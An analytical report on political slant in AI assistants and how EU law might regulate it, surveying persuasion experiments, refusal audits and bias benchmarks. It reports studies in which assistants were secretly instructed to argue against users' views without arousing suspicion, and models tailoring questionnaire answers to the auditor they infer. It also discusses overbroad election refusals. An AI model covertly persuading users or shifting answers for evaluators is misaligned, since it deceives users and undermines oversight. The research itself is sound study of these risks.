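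The authority also called on the companies to prevent their systems from being used for voting advice. Van der Burgt compared this with how chatbots already refuse to help people make improvised weapons. The companies don't seem to have adopted a general refusal to give voting advice. In April 2026, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots still tended to favour certain parties when Danes asked whom to vote for. The researchers, who are affiliated with Denmark's national centre for AI in society, judged the chatbots unsuitable for election advice.

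Refusing also has drawbacks. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that nobody should let a chatbot choose their party, but that chatbots are good at explaining the concepts in voting questionnaires. In his team's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. A chatbot that refused only to recommend a party would keep most of this benefit, but companies haven't always been able to limit refusals so precisely.

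### Refusals in ten languages

In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues audited how chatbots handled the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They focused on refusals, where a filter on top of the model blocks the answer. Earlier in 2024, they had worked with the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur*, which found that chatbots would write campaign strategies that included disinformation. Microsoft promised to add safeguards to Copilot, the assistant built into Bing.

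To see how well these worked, the researchers wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about each election, and asked Copilot each one twice in ten languages. For the European election, Copilot blocked 93 percent of the English questions but only 28 percent of the Dutch ones and 23 percent of the Greek ones. It also did badly in German, so Microsoft neglecting small languages can't fully explain the results.

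A smaller manual test compared the other companies' chatbots. Gemini refused 98 percent of the election questions, while ChatGPT answered nearly all of them. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that no EU country has compulsory voting, but several do, including Belgium.

When the researchers returned to Copilot three months later, its refusal rates had become more consistent across languages, but worse. It refused 30 percent of English questions, down from 90 percent, and 28 percent of Polish ones, down from 80 percent. Microsoft had given little explanation for the change, and the researchers noticed it only by chance.

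Stanusch and colleagues argue that strict, consistent refusal is better than ChatGPT's approach. This is debatable, since a filter that blocks 98 percent of election questions also blocks many that an assistant could answer accurately and usefully. A bigger problem for cumulative slant is that these filters respond to questions about elections. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the key terms in the Dutch questions, and Copilot blocked 74 percent of the versions about the US election and 39 percent of those about the European one. A question about last month's electricity bill contains no such terms, so even a perfect filter would let the slanted answer through.

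The audit does show that the DSA can apply to an assistant's treatment of elections. Copilot was part of Bing, which the Commission had already designated under the DSA. In March 2024 the Commission asked Bing and seven other services how they were managing generative AI's risks to elections, and in May it asked Bing for documents missing from its first reply. The questions concerned risks such as invented facts and fakes. The companies' replies are not public.

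### Is Romania a precedent?

The Commission's best-known election case under the DSA concerns Romania. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled poorly and declared no campaign spending, won the first round of the presidential election after a wave of support on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result in December, days before the run-off, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok later that month.

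The TikTok investigation gives some support to the view that the DSA covers slant. Many of the videos were lawful opinions about a candidate. The Commission was examining how TikTok had managed the risk of spreading them, so it didn't have to show that any particular video was illegal.

But the Commission was concerned about coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommender system and about the platform's handling of political advertisements and paid political content. Someone was suspected of secretly organising or paying for the support. In the nuclear-power example, nobody is knowingly hiding anything. The annulment is even less useful as a precedent, because the court applied Romanian constitutional and electoral law and was deciding whether an election was valid, not whether a company had managed its risks properly.

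So even a decision against TikTok would establish only that a platform must guard against hidden campaigns that use lawful content. The case would be closer to slant if TikTok's own algorithm had favoured Georgescu without outside manipulation. If the Commission acted on those facts alone, providers of AI assistants would have reason to worry.

### Slow influence and the electoral calendar

Election rules are a poor fit for influence that builds up over years. If a country votes every four years and a company takes extra care from six months before each election until one month after, the extra care covers seven of every 48 months. Someone who reads slightly slanted answers about energy during the other 41 may have made up their mind before the campaign begins. The company could even correct its assistant for those seven months, let the slant return afterwards, and still follow the Commission's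 advice on timing.

Widening the window would help a little. The EU has 27 member states with national, regional and local elections, so an assistant used throughout the EU is nearly always close to a vote somewhere. A company might find it easier to keep its safeguards on permanently than to switch them on and off by country. But even permanent safeguards wouldn't solve the problem of subject matter, because most contested questions never appear on a ballot by themselves. A view on nuclear reactors, for example, may be only one of dozens of considerations in someone's vote.

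There is still a case for concentrating on elections, because interference with speech is easiest to justify there. A restriction that lasts a few months burdens speech less than a permanent one, the decision at stake is known in advance, and voters can't take back a vote if they later learn that the advice was wrong. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may need to restrict some expression before an election in ways that would normally be unacceptable, to protect voters' free choice.

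In that case, Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, had distributed leaflets setting out where candidates stood on abortion. British law allowed unauthorised people to spend only £5 on such material during an election, and the Court held that this limit violated her freedom of expression. If a campaigner who openly wants to influence voters has that much protection, a state would need good reasons to restrict an assistant that is merely answering questions.

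Such reasons probably exist for voting advice. The parties' published positions supply a baseline, the Dutch test found large errors, and an assistant that declines to name a party can still explain what each one proposes. A rule limited to voting advice would be fairly easy to defend in court, but it would not change answers about reactors.

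## How far assistants shift opinion and whether the shifts add up

Most of the legal tests depend on how slanted answers affect readers. Experiments leave little doubt that an assistant can change political opinions when someone instructs it to and the user sets out to discuss politics. In ordinary use the effect seems much smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. Nobody seems to have tested a slant as mild as the one in the nuclear-power example.

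### One persuasive conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on deliberate persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues, from a list of 707, with one of 19 language models that were told to argue for a particular side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

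The best-known models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points, with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 9.1 for Grok 3. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Those told to focus on facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than those simply told to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. An assistant that gives everyone the same slanted selection of facts about reactors would therefore be only slightly less persuasive than one that tailors its arguments to each user.

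Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

But the inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A law aimed only at false statements would therefore leave most of a model's persuasive power intact.

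Opinions about candidates are harder to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the results, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained after a month. They think political advertising realistically shifts the vote by less than one percentage point.

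People who initially opposed the chatbot's position moved further. Likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a chatbot for about six minutes, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. In Massachusetts, the shift on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs reached double digits. Most people's views on nuclear power are probably less fixed than their views on Trump, so the Massachusetts result may be a better guide to how far assistants could shift opinion on nuclear power.

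None of these studies tested cumulative slant. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and had agreed to talk about politics. The results show roughly what a model can do when it openly argues one side for several minutes. Mentioning Finland before Flamanville in a reply about an electricity bill is a much weaker form of persuasion.

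### Slant that nobody asked for

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested something closer to slant, with the persuasion hidden in a writing tool. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

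People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Some of them were simply saving effort, but the lean also appeared among people who took four to six minutes over five sentences. More importantly, it carried over into a survey afterwards. In the control group 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured it. The difference amounts to about 0.2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and it allows comparisons between experiments with different scales.)

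Few participants noticed. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10 percent said that its suggestions were unbalanced. When it disagreed, 30 percent did.

The model's lean was extreme, though. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86 percent supported its assigned side and 8 percent were balanced. The split in the nuclear-power example is only 60 to 40. If the effect shrank in proportion to the lean, it would be about a quarter as large, but it might just as easily disappear once the lean fell below some threshold.

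*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study from the same line of research, used more divisive topics, such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes moved towards the AI's position. The shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and a disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's answers didn't prevent the shift.

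A suggestion can influence even someone who rejects it. One possible explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with an AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating the ideas in front of them. A user who deletes a sentence about Finland's repository has still spent a few seconds thinking about Finland instead of Flamanville.

Conversations can have a similar effect. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed American political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which they had. Supporters of both parties shifted their opinions and budget allocations towards the model's bias. This is some evidence that partisans can be swayed even by a bias they dislike. But the researchers had again built in the bias deliberately, and they measured its effect over a short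 task.

### When the assistant edits the user's own words

The letter to the member of parliament raises a different problem because the assistant might influence its reader. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied both writers and readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion.

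The writers changed the AI's version only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales of 0 to 100, when they read the AI-assisted text. The distortion was smaller but still present when the model had only reworked the writer's own paragraph. A member of parliament who receives a hundred letters written this way may think constituents feel more strongly about reactors than they do.

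Letters for and against reactors would both sound firmer, so this isn't cumulative slant in the strict sense. It would favour one side only if that side's supporters used assistants more. But it does affect readers. In a follow-up with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than paragraphs people wrote alone. The gap was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and disappeared where the AI had changed that little.

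Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the distortion. Warning writers made no reliable difference, and neither did instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance. Generating several drafts and picking the one that a specially trained model predicted would distort least cut the exaggeration by 55 percent. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's text fell from 59 to 49 percent, so a company that took this measure under the DSA would make its product less popular.

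Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models shift text towards one side of an issue when they edit it. They had models turn a one-sentence argument into a social media post and improve an existing post. Five classifiers per topic scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the score after editing minus the score before. They counted only edits that left the text on its original side, since few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

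In the improvement task, Google's Gemma model shifted posts on all six topics, in favour of the subject in every case except atheism. It made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the shifts probably don't reflect a party preference and may come partly from a general tendency towards positive wording. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI made writers seem friendlier and more optimistic. This tendency could still matter for nuclear power, where positive wording favours building plants.

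### From one edit to a whole network

People who read an edited post may then write posts of their own. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model from sociology to study this process on a social network where an AI edits what people say to one another. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by averaging their original opinion with the edited opinions of the people who influence them.

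Two numbers determine how far the edits spread. *Stubbornness*, L, is the weight people give to their original opinion. *Fidelity*, m, is the weight the AI gives to the opinion in the text it edits. The remaining weight, 1 − m, goes to the AI's own neutral point, so the AI acts like an extra acquaintance who never changes their mind. If everyone is equally stubborn, everyone uses the AI, and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, then:

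average long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − L) / (L + (1 − L)(1 − m))

The one-off bias is the average change that the AI would make by editing everyone's original opinion once.

Suppose average support for reactors is 0.50, the AI's neutral point is 0.60, L is 0.3 and m is 0.8. One edit moves the average opinion a fifth of the way to 0.60, so the one-off bias is 0.02. The multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. The total shift is therefore about 0.032, which brings average support to about 0.532.

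The shift exceeds the one-off bias because people react to edited posts and the AI then edits their reactions. In the first round, readers give the edited posts a weight of 0.7, which moves the average by 0.014. Each later round adds 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8) as much as the one before, so the next two steps are about 0.008 and 0.004. Average support never reaches the AI's neutral point.

The table gives the multiplier for other values.

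| Stubbornness (L) | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If people give at least half the weight to their original views, the network doesn't amplify the bias. The multiplier is largest where the AI changes each text least, so a large multiplier can accompany a small total shift. With L at 0.3 and the same neutral point, raising m from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.1 but cuts the total shift from 0.032 to about 0.010.

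Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped some of the simplifying assumptions and simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, basing the AI's edits on Gemma's edits to real posts. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was strongest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority.

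The figure of 8.9 comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed such a change in a population. In the simple formula, a multiplier that high requires L to be about 0.1 or lower, so people would have to give about nine-tenths or more of the weight to what others post. Real users also read newspapers and talk to friends whose words no AI has edited. Much of what an assistant writes never enters a network; a child's essay, for example, may have only one reader.

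### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez and colleagues tested how a hidden lean in an AI assistant affects real users over time. They built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which ran from August to September 2026. The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money.

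For eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The others used the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, an effect only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a referendum. The hidden arguments would have changed the vote by one percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

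The main difficulty was that few conversations gave the assistant a chance to bring up UBI. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create more opportunities.

The rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short. The sentences naming UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

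Participants also gave their views on UBI every week, and the effect showed no sign of growing. This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that small influences add up. But each weekly survey had only one question on UBI, and each estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04, so a slow rise from zero to 0.034 could easily have gone unnoticed.

The result doesn't apply neatly to slant, because the assistant had to bring up a subject the user hadn't mentioned, whereas a slanted assistant only has to answer the questions about energy that people already ask. A smaller test within the same project came closer to that situation. During the settling-in period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations,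 close to what Jakesch and colleagues had found, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

When an assistant's answers to a direct question lean clearly to one side, they can have a modest effect on opinion that lasts for weeks. How much this matters depends on how often people ask such questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 of these a year, spread across all these subjects, and only a few would concern energy.

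A change of one percentage point could still decide a close referendum. If two million assistant users voted, one point would be 20,000 votes, five times as many as in the earlier example, where the lean changed one vote in 500. But the assistant in the experiment argued against each person's view, whereas a company that favoured reactors would spend much of its effort on people who already agreed.

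### Why the effect might fade

Opinions tend to drift back after a conversation. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, between a third and two-fifths of the effect of one conversation remained after a month. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that most effects of a single chatbot conversation had faded by the follow-up survey, and says that repeated exposure may be necessary for lasting change.

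Whether repeated shifts add up despite fading depends on what happens after the first month. Suppose slanted answers shift a user by one unit every month, and 40 percent of each shift survives its first month. If the remainder keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total levels off at about 1.7 units, however long the user stays with the assistant. If the surviving 40 percent is permanent, the total after twelve months is 5.4 units and still rising. None of the experiments described here followed people for long enough to distinguish between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that every month's answers are equally persuasive, although the tenth mention of Finland's repository is probably less persuasive than the first.

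Other sources can cancel an assistant's influence. Vargiu and Nai stress that voters outside an experiment get many contrasting messages and can ignore the ones they dislike. Someone who has just read in a newspaper about the costs of the Flamanville nuclear plant is unlikely to forget them because an assistant put carbon emissions first in its answer.

Users can also leave. In the UBI experiment, people given the secretly persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. They didn't trust it measurably less or send it fewer messages, so any commercial penalty was still hypothetical after eight weeks. If people did move to assistants that agreed with them, a company's bias would mostly reach those who already shared it, which would limit persuasion but might harden existing views.

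Distrust reduces persuasion more when people have a specific reason for it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against common economic misconceptions and found that it persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and a label made no significant difference even though nearly everyone believed it. This suggests that the disclosure duty in Article 50 of the AI Act may do little to reduce persuasion. It also means that distrust offers little protection against a slant too mild to notice.

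### Why it might build

Repeated exposure to a biased AI increases people's own bias in some tasks. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their judgements became more biased. But judging faces is quick and ambiguous, and participants had no other source to consult. Opinions about reactors are tied to other beliefs, which may make them harder to change.

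An assistant that remembers its user might also become more influential over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for personal advice every day for five days, and those with personalised models came to seek advice and share information differently. The study did not cover politics. In the UBI experiment, people who already trusted the assistant seemed to shift their opinions more than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations versus 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance.

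Tsirtsis and colleagues found a shared lean across model families, which weakens two of the reasons for expecting effects to fade. Switching assistants may not expose a person to a different lean, and a friend's opinion is a less independent check if the friend's assistant leans the same way. As more people write with assistants, more of the sources that seem to compete with them will have passed through similar models.

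The models keep improving. Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested models from 2025 and earlier, found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, and that changes in later training could have a larger effect. When Velez and colleagues had people openly discuss UBI with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, one conversation shifted opinions by 0.8 standard deviations. A company that trained its assistant to persuade, rather than just instructing it to, might also shift opinions more than the UBI experiment suggests.

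### What remains unmeasured

The biggest gap in the research is that researchers have generally given their models strong instructions to lean one way, because detecting the effect of a weak lean would require enormous samples. They have also mostly studied one topic at a time. An assistant that leaned the same way on energy, taxes and immigration might shift someone's general political outlook even if its effect on each topic were negligible, or the lean might just become easier to notice.

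The lack of long-term evidence is almost as large a gap. Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but people may use an assistant for years. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* cites research showing that long exposure to slanted traditional media influences decisions. It is an open question whether the same holds for assistants, because a television channel covers politics every evening, while an assistant discusses it only when the user brings it up.

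Researchers also know little about what people do after their opinions shift. Most of the experiments measured answers to survey questions, and someone who moves from 50 to 52 on a scale of support for reactors may vote as before. The participants were mainly British or American, and many were paid to write or chat about subjects they hadn't chosen.

Records of real conversations would cover more people over longer periods, but as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, they don't come from experiments designed to identify causes. If people who often ask about energy become more favourable to reactors, the assistant may have persuaded them, or they may have asked because their views were already changing. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving a random half of its users a model without the lean and surveying both halves about nuclear power a year later. Outsiders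 can't run that test on ChatGPT, and OpenAI has little reason to create evidence that a regulator could use against it.

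## Whether slant can be measured and a breach proved

About 200 varied answers can show that an assistant puts the benefits of nuclear power first in six texts out of ten instead of five. To show that this lean moves readers by half a point on a 100-point scale, a researcher would need nearly 80,000 people. A regulator could therefore prove the lean far more easily than its effect on readers. But even the easier test needs a baseline, and EU law leaves the company to choose one.

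### Slanted compared with what?

The *equal space* standard requires giving both sides of a question the same prominence. The assistant in the nuclear-power example fails it by opening with benefits too often. The standard is easy to apply but hard to defend when the evidence strongly favors one side. If someone asked whether reactors emit much carbon dioxide while running, half the answer would go to the false claim that they do.

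The *median voter* is the person in the middle when a country's voters line up from most opposed to most in favour. If that person mildly supports new reactors, then by this baseline an answer that mildly favours reactors is neutral, and an evenly balanced answer is slanted against them. The baseline changes with the electorate, so the same answer could be neutral in France and slanted in Germany. A change in public opinion could also make an answer slanted without making any sentence in it less true.

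*Expert consensus* follows the evidence on each question. It favours nuclear power on carbon emissions and deaths per unit of electricity, but counts against it on how long recent European projects have taken, so whether six in ten is too many depends on what people ask. Experts can't settle whether to build, because they have no special authority over how much a country should pay for lower emissions.

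*Preserving the user's stance* is a suitable baseline for drafting. If a user wants a letter against a new reactor, a draft that opens with the benefits of reactors is probably slanted, even if the assistant does the same for half its users. This baseline doesn't help with the electricity bill example, because the user hasn't taken a side.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a baseline that people can vote on. Suppose supporters and opponents of reactors rate their approval of three answers from 0 to 1, with these respective scores: 0.80 and 0.45 for a favourable answer, 0.70 and 0.68 for a balanced one, and 0.30 and 0.30 for a refusal. The refusal scores equally with both sides, but it is excluded because both prefer the balanced answer. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, in this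 case the balanced answer.

The test involved 7,434 Americans, 20 divisive issues and 1,600 AI-written answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. The winning answer most often had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. The two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5 percent on average, and people liked them only slightly less than answers that took their own side. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's had no consistent lean, pleasing liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others.

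This is probably the most practical baseline for a regulator, because it doesn't require officials to decide what balance looks like. But participants read one answer per issue, so they couldn't notice a pattern spread over a year. Approval is also a poor test of omissions, since a reader who has never heard of Flamanville won't notice that an answer leaves it out. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes related research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors. Users saw popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral. That research has the same weakness because it measures perceived slant.

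The table applies these baselines to the example.

| Baseline | Is benefits-first in six texts out of ten slanted? |
|---|---|
| Equal space | Yes, towards nuclear power |
| Median voter | No, if that voter mildly supports new reactors; yes, if that voter opposes them |
| Expert consensus | Depends on the mix of questions about safety, emissions, cost and building time |
| User's stance | Yes, in letters for opponents that open with benefits; not applicable where the user has no stated view |
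| Equal approval | Unknown until supporters and opponents rate the answers |

A company free to choose its baseline could pick the one that made its assistant look best. One remedy would be to require it to report results under several baselines. A slant that appeared under most of them would be much harder to dismiss.

### What the current tests measure

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the largest public test, *IssueBench*, which covers writing tasks. They combined 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, to make about 2.49 million prompts. They ran a sample of 636,000 through eight models, five times each, and had one of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, rate every text from "only pro" to "only con".

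The test was run in November 2024, so its scores are out of date, but its method is still usable. On 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the same position. On 111 of those 180, that position was for or against rather than neutral. Some of these were issues like domestic violence, where few people want balance, but others, such as gender-inclusive language, divide the public.

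Röttger and colleagues measured partisan lean by comparing the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues. For each issue, they subtracted the share of texts against it from the share in favour, and did the same with votes. If 60 percent of voters supported reactors and 40 percent opposed them, the voters' score would be +0.20, and an assistant would match it by favouring reactors in six texts out of ten and opposing them in the other four. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. But on the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split (−0.04) while the models scored around −0.5, so a model can lean towards a party's voters on average and still disagree strongly with them on some issues. The voter data came from volunteers on a website, who may not represent either party.

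In the same test, when the prompt asked for a negative text, GPT-4o-mini consistently added some positive points on 86 of the 212 issues. The more favourably it wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a purely critical text. An assistant with a mild preference for reactors might therefore write a weaker letter to the member of parliament for opponents than for supporters.

But IssueBench would probably miss the nuclear-power example. A text that covers both sides and merely mentions the benefits first would count as neutral.

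OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. One of OpenAI's own models scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

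OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure offers limited reassurance, because the total includes answers to non-political requests, such as those for recipes and computer code, and 0.01 percent of a billion answers is still 100,000. More importantly, the grader judges each answer separately. Cumulative slant consists of answers that are each acceptable, so a test could find no biased answers even when there is cumulative slant.

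The test also leaves out answers that rely on web search, which are the only ChatGPT answers the DSA covers on the narrow reading. OpenAI would have to extend the test before using it for its first risk assessment.

Anthropic's method of comparing paired answers comes closer to what a regulator would need. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposite sides, and a Claude model judges whether both prompts in a pair got equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that by September 2026 Mythos 5.1 had reached 98.3 percent without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Much of the gain came from treating requests for funny political stories more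 evenly.

Stray and colleagues call the companies' tests proprietary and opaque. This is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. A more serious concern is that Claude graded Anthropic's own models, though Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs when Anthropic also used GPT-5 as a grader. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 percent. The two models still graded somewhat differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, and the gap between graders was largest for Llama 4.

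Testing with paired prompts can also miss slant. A model could write equally good essays for and against reactors on request and still put benefits first whenever nobody asks for a side, so it could score 98.3 percent and have the lean in the example. Anthropic concedes that other measures of bias might give very different results, and that its test covers mainly American politics and only single exchanges.

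The restriction to American politics matters for the DSA, which requires companies to consider linguistic differences. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading rules to prompts in different languages and reports that political neutrality varies with the language. Its measure includes differences in how a model treats the two sides, such as how many more caveats it adds to an essay against something than to one in favour. OpenAI says its early results show the same main types of bias across regions. Both findings could be right, because the same types of bias can differ in size or direction.

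### Why questionnaires predict so little

Many headlines about left-wing chatbots come from a simpler method, in which researchers give a model a multiple-choice political questionnaire and score its answers. But users rarely ask an assistant to agree or disagree with a list of statements, and the model's answers depend heavily on who seems to be asking.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard questionnaires. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the person asking claimed, in one added sentence, to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 percent.

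Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since a model that already gives mostly left-leaning answers has little room to move left. But Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to guess who was asking when the prompt didn't say. The models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies, and when asked which answer that person wanted, they picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. A model's account of its own reasoning isn't very reliable, but these replies suggest that a questionnaire partly measures how a model responds to people it takes to be researchers or pollsters.

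Even a reliable questionnaire score might not predict how a model behaves in other tasks. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the opinions models stated with how the models' edits shifted users' posts. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in editing bias. Models spoke favourably of atheism but made posts about it more hostile. A regulator who asked an assistant for its view on nuclear power would learn little about how it helps with a child's essay on the subject.

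### One line in Grok's instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit of X's "Explain this post" feature largely avoids the baseline problem. They asked whether Grok treated posts on the two sides of the abortion debate alike, so they did not have to decide what a neutral explanation of a post would be.

The 78 posts, half pro-choice and half pro-life, came from a 2016 research collection. The researchers used only posts that were still live, and took no more than one from each account. They sent X's published prompt to Grok through xAI's developer interface, with web search and X search switched on. Each reply contained three claims. GPT-5.4 classified all 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life, with five examples of each as a guide.

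The *support bias* is the share of Grok's claims about pro-life posts that were pro-life, minus the share of its claims about pro-choice posts that were pro-choice. It would be zero if Grok supported both sides equally often. The estimate was 0.24, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Since 35 percent of the claims about pro-choice posts supported them, this implies that nearly 60 percent of the claims about pro-life posts supported those. The *opposition bias*, which compares how often Grok contradicted each side, was much smaller, at 0.04.

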